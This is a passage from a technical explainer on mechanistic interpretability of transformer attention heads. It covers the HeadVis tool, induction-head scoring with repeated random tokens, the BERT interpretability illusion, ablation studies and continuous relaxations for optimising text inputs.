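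HeadVis shows passages grouped by their highest attention weight. It colours each token by the most attention it gives to any key. Hovering over a token shows which keys it attends to. The user can switch the colouring to the most attention each token receives.

The next view helps users check whether passages that look different to a person also produce different vectors in the head. HeadVis selects the query-key pairs with the longest weighted values $a_{ij} f_j$ and collects their queries, keys and weighted values into three sets. It runs principal component analysis (PCA) on each set to find the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues treat this only as a source of hypotheses, because directions of high variance may have no influence on the attention score, and behaviours may separate only in dimensions that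 PCA leaves out.

Finally, HeadVis can break an attention score down into latents. These come from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Suppose the residual stream at the query position is approximately $\sum_a p_a g_a$ and at the key position approximately $\sum_b r_b g_b$, where $p_a$ and $r_b$ are the activations of the latents and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are their directions. The score is linear in each of the two vectors, so

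$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b p_a\, r_b \left(g_a W_{QK}\, g_b^\top\right).$$

In QK attribution, each term combines a latent at the query position with one at the key position, and the largest terms show which pairs produced the score. The factor in parentheses, called a virtual weight, depends only on the model's weights and the two latents, so it is the same for every text. OV attribution similarly splits the head's output into terms, each pairing a latent at the attended token with a latent that the output affects at the query position.

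### A head that matches rhymes

The first of the four heads performs a loose form of induction. An ordinary induction head needs an earlier copy of the current token, but in one of this head's top passages, the strongest attention is from "gleam", which has not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

QK attribution explains the match. The leading pair is a query-side latent for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side latent for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in an ordinary induction head, the OV circuit then reads "the current token is a line break" at the attended position and writes "the next token is a line break". The matching is looser than in ordinary induction because it uses sound instead of the token's identity. Replacing "gleam" with a word that doesn't rhyme would test this explanation directly.

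Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match words with their translations, words with their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. These looser heads tend to be in the middle layers, while induction heads in early layers often copy literally. The induction score counts only exact matches between tokens, so reading the passages can reveal looser heads that the score misses.

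### A head whose rule has an exception

Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width. In its top passages from a broad corpus, the head attends from a line break to the previous one, which was already known. It also attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and between the two tokens that make up a year, from "776" to "1" in "1776".

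The PCA views supported this division. Queries, keys and weighted values each formed three clusters that matched the behaviours, and few of the passages that Luger and colleagues looked at fell outside them. Without the broad corpus, the head's label would still cover only a third of this list.

The passages and the attributions both suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999, since the tokeniser splits all of them into "1" and three more digits. Luger and colleagues then put one year after another into a fixed prompt and found strong attention only from 1000 to 1986. A list of top passages contains only cases in which the head attended strongly, so it can't show exceptions to a rule.

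### A head with no multiple-choice questions among its top passages

Another head was known to select answers to multiple-choice questions. In the earlier analysis, a query latent for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" matched a key latent for "correct answer", and the OV circuit copied the answer's label. None of the top passages from the broad corpus was a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues point out that such questions are a small part of the data and that the model is unlikely to use a whole head only for them.

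The other views were less helpful than they were for the line-width head. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, and PCA produced one continuous cloud. Attributions were more informative. In multiple-choice questions, code that classifies sentiment, and dialogues, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant, at a point where the model was about to produce matching content, and the OV circuit copied the attended content.

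However, different latents were active in each case, so this could have been one behaviour or many that follow the same template. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" latent through the head's key weights and found that other latents for relevant content ended up pointing in a similar direction. These latents are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the key weights bring them together. The same happened on the query side. When they repeated the analysis for the year behaviour of the line-width head, the closest latents were all about years.

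Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and a description as loose as "relevant content" is hard to refute. A person or another model could check a more precise description against every passage and pick out those that don't fit.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head's most active query and key tokens are mainly place names, with some names of people and teams. In one passage, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids attending between things that belong together. They wrote sentences to test this, and the head attended from "Madrid" more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić,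 who did.

They then generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all are in a certain country, though one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking one of the five at random would give 20%.

The head's queries and keys show how it does this. Luger and colleagues subtracted the average query from the head's query for each country, and the average key from its key for each city. A country's query then had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

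The foreign city therefore gets the attention because the head gives the domestic cities low scores. If the four domestic cities score −2 and the foreign one 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention among the five, even though its own score is unremarkable. A viewer that highlights the most attended token would suggest that the head matches foreign cities, when it specifically matches domestic ones and lowers their scores.

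This mechanism explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text. Some of its top passages aren't about places, and in others the head attends between places that are all in the same region. The constructed sentences clearly showed one behaviour, but not how much of the head's activity it covers.

### When the token on the page is not the cause

One top passage fit the odd-one-out pattern even though it looked like noise. The head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87. Luger and colleagues found that the largest term in the attribution paired an Ivory Coast latent at the query with a Zambia latent at "a". The word itself has nothing to do with Zambia, but the passage was about a trip there.

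They tested this explanation by replacing Ivory Coast with other place names.

| Name at the query position | Attention to "a" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 | −0.99 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Zambia | 0.08 | −2.44 |

The fall to 0.08 for Zambia supports the explanation, and the result for Lusaka suggests that the head responds to more than the country's name. But much of the fall has another cause. Replacing Ivory Coast with a typical third country lowers the log-odds by 2.9, two thirds of the 4.3 drop for Zambia. So the head also responds to something about Ivory Coast in this passage other than its not being Zambia.

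The Zambia latent was active at "a" because of an earlier head. HeadVis can rank a model's heads by their attention between two chosen positions, and Luger and colleagues used this to find a head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, earlier in the text. That head's OV circuit wrote the same Zambia latents that the later head read. This is K-composition, in which one head's output becomes part of another head's keys.

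Any head after the first layer can behave in this way. Let $t_j$ be the embedding of the token at the key position and $c_j^{(m)}$ the vector that an earlier component $m$ has added there. If we again leave out normalisation, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (t_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_m \frac{q_i \cdot \left(c_j^{(m)} W_K\right)}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

A viewer displays the token, which determines the first term directly. The first layer has no earlier components, so a head there can use only the token and its position. The sum grows with depth, which fits Luger and colleagues' experience that attention patterns are harder to read in middle layers than in early ones. The query can also contain information from elsewhere in the text, so a passage may activate a head strongly because of something several sentences away from both tokens the viewer highlights.

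### The interpretability illusion

Even a clear pattern in the top passages may be a product of the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched four corpora containing 624,712 sentences in total. They took the vector that BERT's last layer computes at a special token standing for the whole sentence, and treated each of its 768 coordinates as a neuron. The top sentences for neuron 221 had an obvious theme in each corpus, but the theme differed between corpora.

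| Corpus | Sentences | Theme of the top examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | The meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | A historical event, introduced by its date |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, bag or coat |

Someone who saw only the Quora questions could reasonably have concluded that the neuron detects song titles. To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Some sets were the top ten for one of 25 neurons, others were the top ten for one of 33 random directions, and 29 sets were random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns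 across the four corpora.

The result for random directions is the strongest evidence against the method. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates, with no particular reason to correspond to a concept. If its top ten sentences look as meaningful as a neuron's, then a pattern in the neuron's top ten is poor evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction lie in a different part of that space for each corpus. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy.

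BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of a corpus in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. The most isolated 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the top places, but the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these questions, or even the most isolated 10%.

The last reason is that people find patterns too readily. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets and another reported 40 in 25.

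The illusion can also arise with attention heads, which Bolukbasi and colleagues did not study, because the projection of a head's output onto a direction, $h_i \cdot u$, is the same kind of quantity as those they examined. Purely positional patterns are less prone to it, because a researcher can check on any text whether a head attends to the previous token. The answer-selection head is close to a real case, since multiple-choice questions led to one description of it and its top passages from a broad corpus suggested another.

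### Checking a pattern that the top passages suggest

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports a check of this kind for certain neurons, each paired with an attention head. The prompts that most activated each neuron came from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and every set of top prompts drew on at least two of them. Each neuron also promotes a particular next token, which makes a consistent meaning more likely. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. Prompts from two datasets may also lack variety, since two collections of web pages can be very similar.

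Another check is to look at the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each of four corpora by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and asked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four. If the trends in the four corpora were independent, that figure would be about 0.5%, so some neurons seem to have a meaning that carries over between corpora, but most trends are specific to one corpus. The equivalent for a head is to read passages from every range of attention weight and see how far the suspected pattern continues as the weight falls.

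Editing the input is a more direct test, because it changes one thing and leaves the rest of the passage the same. The experiments with years and African countries did this, and each revealed something that the original passages had not. But an edit tests only an explanation the researcher has already thought of, and that explanation often came from the top passages.

### Evidence on extreme activations since 2025

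Research from 2025 and 2026 supports treating extreme activations as a sign that something specific is present, but gives reasons to doubt that they describe everything a head does. The best support comes from *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for a known concept, such as "joy" or "car". Most activations along these directions were uninformative. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens that did not. A few very high activations were informative, and most images that contained the concept had at least one.

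Goldberg and colleagues then detected concepts using only the highest activations. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On COCO, a set of photographs, F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. On three text datasets, the gain over the best alternative was 0.09 to 0.12. Detection got worse when they included activations below the top 5% to 10% for the concept. This complicates the advice to sample the whole range, because a correct description may not fit passages from the lower ranges.

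However, Goldberg and colleagues started from known concepts and asked whether extreme activations identify them. A researcher reading a head's top passages has to infer an unknown concept from the extreme activations. High activations can reliably indicate a concept even if the head has other behaviours that seldom appear in its top passages.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a head in the small open model Pythia-160M whose behaviour often doesn't match its label. Earlier researchers had called it a previous-token head, based on a task about completing sentences with the right name. On 150 passages from the Pile, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The top passages for a head like this could still all show perfect previous-token attention, just as they would for a head that always attends to the previous token. The 42% doesn't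 prove that the head has another function, because a head that attends to an attention sink when its function isn't needed would also get a low figure.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) raises a broader doubt about whether a head has a fixed role. It classifies heads by whether they improve, reduce or don't affect a model's performance on a task. The distribution of these roles was very similar in four variants of a model but differed between tasks, and over half of the heads helped with mathematics. The paper suggests that what a head does depends on what the other heads are doing. If so, the passages that most activate a head aren't enough to determine its function without experiments on the rest of the model.

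Researchers can also study attention patterns without selecting only those with the strongest activations. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) collected 72 million patterns from the StarCoder2 models as they completed real Java code. They treated each pattern as a picture and trained an image model to fill in missing parts. From the patterns alone, they could predict whether a completion would be correct with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Switching off heads selected with this method improved the models' accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made performance collapse. Patterns well outside the strongest activations therefore also contain information about the model's behaviour. But the image model receives only the shape of a pattern, so a researcher still has to read the text to find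 out which tokens the head was matching.

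## How do synthetic prompts identify induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads?

To test a head for a suspected behaviour, a researcher writes a prompt on which that behaviour would produce a particular attention pattern, then measures how much of the head's attention follows the pattern. The researcher knows from the start which tokens the head might be matching, which they would have to work out if they used a real passage. In terms of activation maximisation, the prompt is a person's guess at an input that makes a pattern statistic large. The most common choice is a block of random tokens repeated once, which tests for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads at the same time.

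### Three scores from one prompt

The prompt opens with a start token at position 0, a special token that marks the beginning of a text. Then come $n$ random tokens at positions 1 to $n$, and the same tokens in the same order at positions $n+1$ to $2n$. From a query position $i$ in the second copy, the previous token is 1 position back, the earlier copy of the current token is $n$ back, and the token after that earlier copy is $n-1$ back. Each score is the average attention weight at one of these offsets:

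$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n}, \qquad I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-(n-1)}.$$

$P$ is the previous-token score, $D$ the duplicate-token score and $I$ the induction score. With $n = 4$ and the words "lamp", "seven", "moss" and "quick", the prompt looks like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
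| Token | start | lamp | seven | moss | quick | lamp | seven | moss | quick |

The second "seven" is at position 6. From there, a previous-token head attends to position 5 ("lamp"), a duplicate-token head to position 2 (the first "seven"), and an induction head to position 3 ("moss"). Position 6 can attend to seven positions (0 to 6), so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each of these three positions 1/7, or about 0.14.

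The induction score is the average weight a head gives its induction key across the query positions. If the weights at positions 5 to 8 are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.75. A head that attends evenly would score 0.136, and this baseline falls as the block gets longer, to about 0.014 for 50 tokens.

### Random tokens and controls

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the same token as an induction head without using repetition. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head might attend to "sat" because cats often sit, without using the earlier "cat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used random tokens to exclude heads that attend to any earlier token that would plausibly come next. When a random block repeats, "moss" is predictable after "seven" only because it followed "seven" before. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers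 to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) likewise explains that random prompts avoid the normal statistics of tokens.

Even with random tokens, a head that always attends 49 positions back, whatever the text, gets a perfect induction score when the repeated block is 50 tokens long. Varying the block length distinguishes it from an induction head, whose offset changes with the block length. Blocks of length $n = 2$ can't separate induction from previous-token attention, because the previous token is also the induction key.

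A prompt of the same length without repetition is another useful control. The induction and duplicate-token scores, measured at the same offsets, should fall to about the level expected if attention were spread evenly, while a previous-token head should keep its high score. A head that still scores well at the induction offset is responding to position.

Several random seeds are needed because a block can repeat a token by chance. If we draw 100 tokens independently from GPT-2's vocabulary, there is about a 9% chance that some token occurs twice. An induction head then has two correct keys for that token, but the formula counts only one.

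The start token also matters because, without it, the first random token is likely to become the attention sink. Olsson and colleagues left out the start token in one of their tests by mistake and report that some heads got unusually low scores as a result.

Finally, the researcher needs to state what counts as a high score. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention and found that, for models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, an attention weight had to reach 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 respectively to be above chance at the 1% significance level. Models with such short contexts had seemed to score well only because they had few tokens to attend to.

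### How an induction head finds its key

An induction head has to attend to "moss" because of the token before it. The embedding of "moss" contains nothing about "seven", so an earlier head has to put that information there. On the example prompt, the process has four steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "moss" at position 3 to "seven" at position 2, and adds a vector for "seven" to the residual stream at position 3. It does the same at every other position, so each token's vector also contains its predecessor.
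2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "seven", at position 6. This query matches keys that contain "seven" as a predecessor.
3. Position 3 is the only earlier position with such a key, so it gets most of the attention.
4. The OV circuit reads "moss" at position 3 and raises the logit of "moss" as the next token.

To write the match as a formula, let $t_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$ and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head attends perfectly, the residual stream at position $j$ becomes $t_j + t_{j-1} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$. Leaving out normalisation, position information and whatever earlier heads added at the query position, the induction head's attention score is

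$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{t_i W_{QK}\, t_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{t_i W_{QK} \left(t_{j-1} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at the key position. The second compares the current token with the one just before the key position, and training has to make this term large when those two tokens match. This is K-composition, which is also how a word came to carry information about Zambia in the HeadVis example.

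The account implies that a one-layer model can't have induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues found none in theirs. They then changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the keys at its own position and the one before, which gives a head information about the previous token without help from another head. Unlike ordinary one-layer models, those with this change improved sharply at using earlier text to predict later text.

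Some evidence suggests that GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream, can produce the same attention pattern by a second route. In this route, a duplicate-token head replaces the previous-token head. It attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and attends there, so the information enters through its query instead of its key. Both routes give the same induction score, so we can't use it to determine which one a head uses.

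### Matching and copying

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by where it attends (prefix matching) and which token it promotes (copying).

Each prompt for prefix matching had a start token followed by four copies of a block of 25 random tokens, which excluded the most and least common ones. The score was the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies, over ten such prompts. The copying test calculated how the head's output changed the logits of the tokens in a random sequence, and kept only the increases relative to the average logit. The score depended on the attended token's share of the total increase, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Previous-token attention was measured on real text instead of random tokens.

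Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters that show why the two scores can differ. One head copies text literally, one matches words with their translations, and one matches lines of the same type in a list.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

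The translation head attends like an induction head but raises the attended token's logit much less. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further.

Researchers disagree about whether the test needs a copying score. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for prefix matching alone, because nearly all heads copy to some extent and copying therefore does little to distinguish induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives a reason to keep both. It looked for the training examples that cause induction heads to form, and a measure of the whole head found them better than a measure of prefix matching alone. The two results are compatible, since a score may be good enough to pick out candidate heads without describing what they do.

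The number of heads labelled as induction heads depends heavily on the criterion. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or around 30 of 1,024, had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, with the highest scores reaching 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying. The top 5% on each score is about 51 heads, but only 7 heads passed both thresholds. If the scores were unrelated, we would expect two or three.

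### The TransformerLens head detector

The `head_detector` module in TransformerLens applies the same idea to any text. The user chooses one of the three kinds of head, and the detector builds a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the attention pattern. For a previous-token head, the ones are just below the diagonal. For a duplicate-token head, they mark every pair of positions with the same token. For an induction head, the detector shifts these marks one position to the right. Users can also supply their own table.

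If $A$ is the attention pattern and $M$ the table of marks, the default score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}},$$

the share of all the head's attention that falls on marked pairs. Because the denominator covers every query position, a perfect induction head can get a low score. On the prompt with "lamp" and "seven", there are nine query positions but only the last four have an induction key. A head that attends perfectly from those four, and to the start token from the other five, scores 4/9, or 0.44. With longer blocks, the score approaches one half.

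The user can exclude attention to the start token, which raises this head's score to 1. The user can also exclude attention from a token to itself. These settings make scores from different studies hard to compare. For example, a perfect head scores 0.44 here, which would be a mediocre score under the formula for $I$.

The detector's second measure uses the absolute difference between the two tables. It allows a more exact prediction, such as 0.2 of the attention on one token and 0.8 on another, whereas the default score would be the same if the shares were reversed.

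### The three kinds of head in a real task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found all three kinds of head in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

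They worked backwards from the prediction. For each head, they replaced its effect on a later part of the model with the effect it had when the model read a similar sentence with three unrelated names, then checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" changed. Using this technique, called path patching, they found 26 heads in seven classes.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which have marked that token as following "John". The duplicate-token and induction heads both send a signal to another class of heads, which stop the final heads from attending to "John". The final heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

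Wang and colleagues then tested the labels on blocks of 100 random tokens, with each block repeated once. Heads 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) and 2.2 had the two highest previous-token scores in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three for duplicate tokens.

The test missed head 0.10, which attends from a repeated name to its earlier copy but otherwise attends mostly to the current token. Random tokens are seldom names, so the prompt rarely triggers this behaviour, but the head matters to the task. Wang and colleagues ablated (switched off) heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. For the results in the table, they also ablated everything outside the 26 heads. The table measures the preference for "Mary" as the difference between the two names' logits,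 which averages 3.56 in the whole model.

| Head | Role | Found on random tokens? | Preference with the rest of its group ablated | After ablating this head too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | Yes | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | No | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | Yes | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | Induction | Yes | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| 6.9 | Induction | Yes | 1.46 | 0.97 |
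| 4.11 | Previous-token | Yes | 2.28 | 1.31 |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | Yes | 1.75 | 1.31 |

Ablating head 0.10 reduces the preference by 1.06, more than twice the 0.45 reduction from ablating head 3.0, which passed the test. Wang and colleagues chose the other ablated heads to bring out each head's contribution, so the drops show that a head can matter but don't measure how much it usually does.

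The induction heads passed the test for both matching and copying, but copying isn't their main function in this task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had the names in different positions, the preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as when they made the same replacement in the heads that receive the signal. Using different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The output of the duplicate-token and induction heads therefore encodes where the first "John" is, not which word it is. The random-token test correctly identified what these heads attend to, but not what the rest of the model uses their output for.

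### Does a high score predict what ablation does?

Ablation can check a head's role without relying on its attention pattern. If a head is responsible for a behaviour, switching it off should impair that behaviour more than switching off other heads. Induction heads are most often linked to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to better predict later text.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 models through training. In all but the one-layer models, in-context learning improved abruptly at the same time as heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared. Ablating heads in small models without feed-forward layers showed that almost all of their in-context learning depended on induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with feed-forward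 layers, and the researchers did no ablations in their largest models.

The method of ablation affects which heads seem important. Olsson and colleagues mainly set a head's output to zero while keeping all later heads' attention patterns unchanged. This captures an induction head's contribution to the prediction. But a previous-token head works by changing where an induction head attends, so this kind of ablation would not remove its main effect.

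Other heads can also compensate for ablated ones. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%. A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't prove that the head didn't contribute.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) extended the comparison to the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B. In few-shot tasks, the prompt gives several solved examples before the question. Heads important for these tasks tended to have higher prefix-matching scores than heads important without examples. Results like this supported the view that induction heads also drive few-shot learning.

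Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that another kind of head, the function vector head, explained most of this connection. Function vector heads write a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. They also calculated an induction score for every head, using 1,000 blocks of 50 random tokens. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

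In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore reduce few-shot accuracy by also removing function vector heads.

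Yin and Steinhardt seem to have found that ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But when they ablated induction heads and spared the top 2% of function vector heads, the drop was apparently about the same as for random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads apparently still caused a large drop.

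The result was different for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th token and the 500th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this improvement more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. So a high induction score predicts that ablating a head will affect how well a model uses a long text, but it is a poor guide to the effect on few-shot accuracy in larger models.

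A head's label may also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and that these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. They never saw a head change in the other direction.

Later studies have paid more attention to the comparison group. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) scores heads on a sequence of 1,000 common tokens repeated once, then ablates increasing numbers of them in order of induction score. For comparison, it ablates random heads from outside the top 300, which keeps strong induction heads out of the random group. This makes the contrast cleaner but does not address function vector heads, which researchers have to identify separately.

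### The same heads on natural text

A repeated random block gives an induction head something to match at every position in the second copy, which ordinary text rarely does. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far each head in GPT-2 small departs from its predicted average behaviour at each occurrence of a token. On natural text, the induction heads were in the bottom third of the network, so ranking heads by this measure on natural text alone would make them look unimportant. On repeated text, four of them showed the largest increases of any heads.

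Induction also accounts for little of a model's total attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that attention to the token after an earlier copy made up less than 2% of Mistral-7B's total attention on prose. A small share of attention can still strongly affect a prediction, but a high induction score doesn't show what a head attends to most of the time. The previous-token head in Pythia-160M that matched its label in only 42% of passages is a similar case.

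The heads may also follow a more selective rule than the test suggests. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports an experiment on two-layer models without feed-forward layers. Ablating a head damages the model, and his group measured how much of that damage they avoided by instead replacing the head's attention with an idealised version. For a previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For an induction head, attending to the first token and to exact one-token matches avoided only about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row avoided another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

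Saanum (2025) also found induction heads that use the tokens before the current one to choose between possible keys. The repeated block can't distinguish these from heads that match only the current token, because all the preceding tokens in the block match too. A prompt such as "red cup fell, blue cup broke, red cup" can distinguish them. A head that matches only "cup" should attend to both "fell" and "broke", while a head that also matches "red" should favour "fell".

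### Behaviours that nobody suspects

These tests measure only behaviours hypothesised in advance. The scores from the repeated block cover a head's attention to three positions and leave out the rest of its attention pattern. A head that scores near zero on all three may be inactive, or it may respond to names, line breaks or grammar, which a random block doesn't reliably contain. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* adds that some heads that process context may not fall back on induction when a text offers nothing else to use.

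The test can still rule out a suspected behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* applied it to ten heads that make a model agree with an opinion stated in the prompt. None of the ten passed both thresholds, which ruled out the obvious alternative that they were ordinary induction heads copying the stated answer. The scores did not lead to the discovery of these heads and do not explain how they work.

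More elaborate prompts also depend on the researcher already having a hypothesis. To test the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues wrote lists in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a colon and a number that labelled the type of line. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. They could write these lists only because they already suspected that the head matched categories. Finding a behaviour that nobody has thought of requires inputs from another source, such as a corpus or an optimisation procedure.

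## What happens when token embeddings are optimised as continuous vectors?

A continuous relaxation makes gradient ascent possible on text by letting each position hold any vector, or a blend of tokens, instead of a single real token during the search. The researcher then has to convert the result to real tokens, which may remove much of the activation.

### Four relaxations

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared four relaxations, each of which deals with a problem in the one before. Let $E$ be the list of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ that enter the model at $n$ positions, and $F(E)$ the target. The simplest relaxation optimises the vectors themselves:

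$$\max_E F(E).$$

Snapping replaces each optimised vector with the nearest token embedding. But the search doesn't keep the vectors close to token embeddings, so the nearest one may be far away and may not activate the target at all.

The second relaxation optimises a weight for every token instead. Let $W_E$ be the embedding table, with one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The input is then

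$$E = X W_E,$$

where each row of $X$ holds the weights for one position. For real text every row is one-hot, but here the weights can take any value. The researcher can simply pick the token with the largest weight. However, weights can become very large or negative, which makes them unlike any one-hot vector. They also hardly restrict the input. BERT has 30,522 tokens and embeddings of only 768 numbers, so some combination of weights produces practically any vector.

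A softmax over the vocabulary makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$e_i = \sum_v p_{iv}\, w_v, \qquad p_{iv} = \frac{e^{x_{iv}}}{\sum_u e^{x_{iu}}}.$$

Each input vector is now a weighted average of real embeddings. Because language models are not linear, an even blend of many tokens may activate the target more strongly than any one of them. If the target were a linear function of the input vector, no blend could activate it more strongly than the best single token. The largest weight in an even blend may be only a few per cent, so keeping only that token discards nearly all of the blend.

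Gumbel-softmax, the fourth relaxation, adds random noise $g_{iv}$ and a temperature $\tau$:

$$\tilde p_{iv} = \frac{e^{(\log p_{iv} + g_{iv})/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{(\log p_{iu} + g_{iu})/\tau}}, \qquad g_{iv} = -\log(-\log r_{iv}),$$

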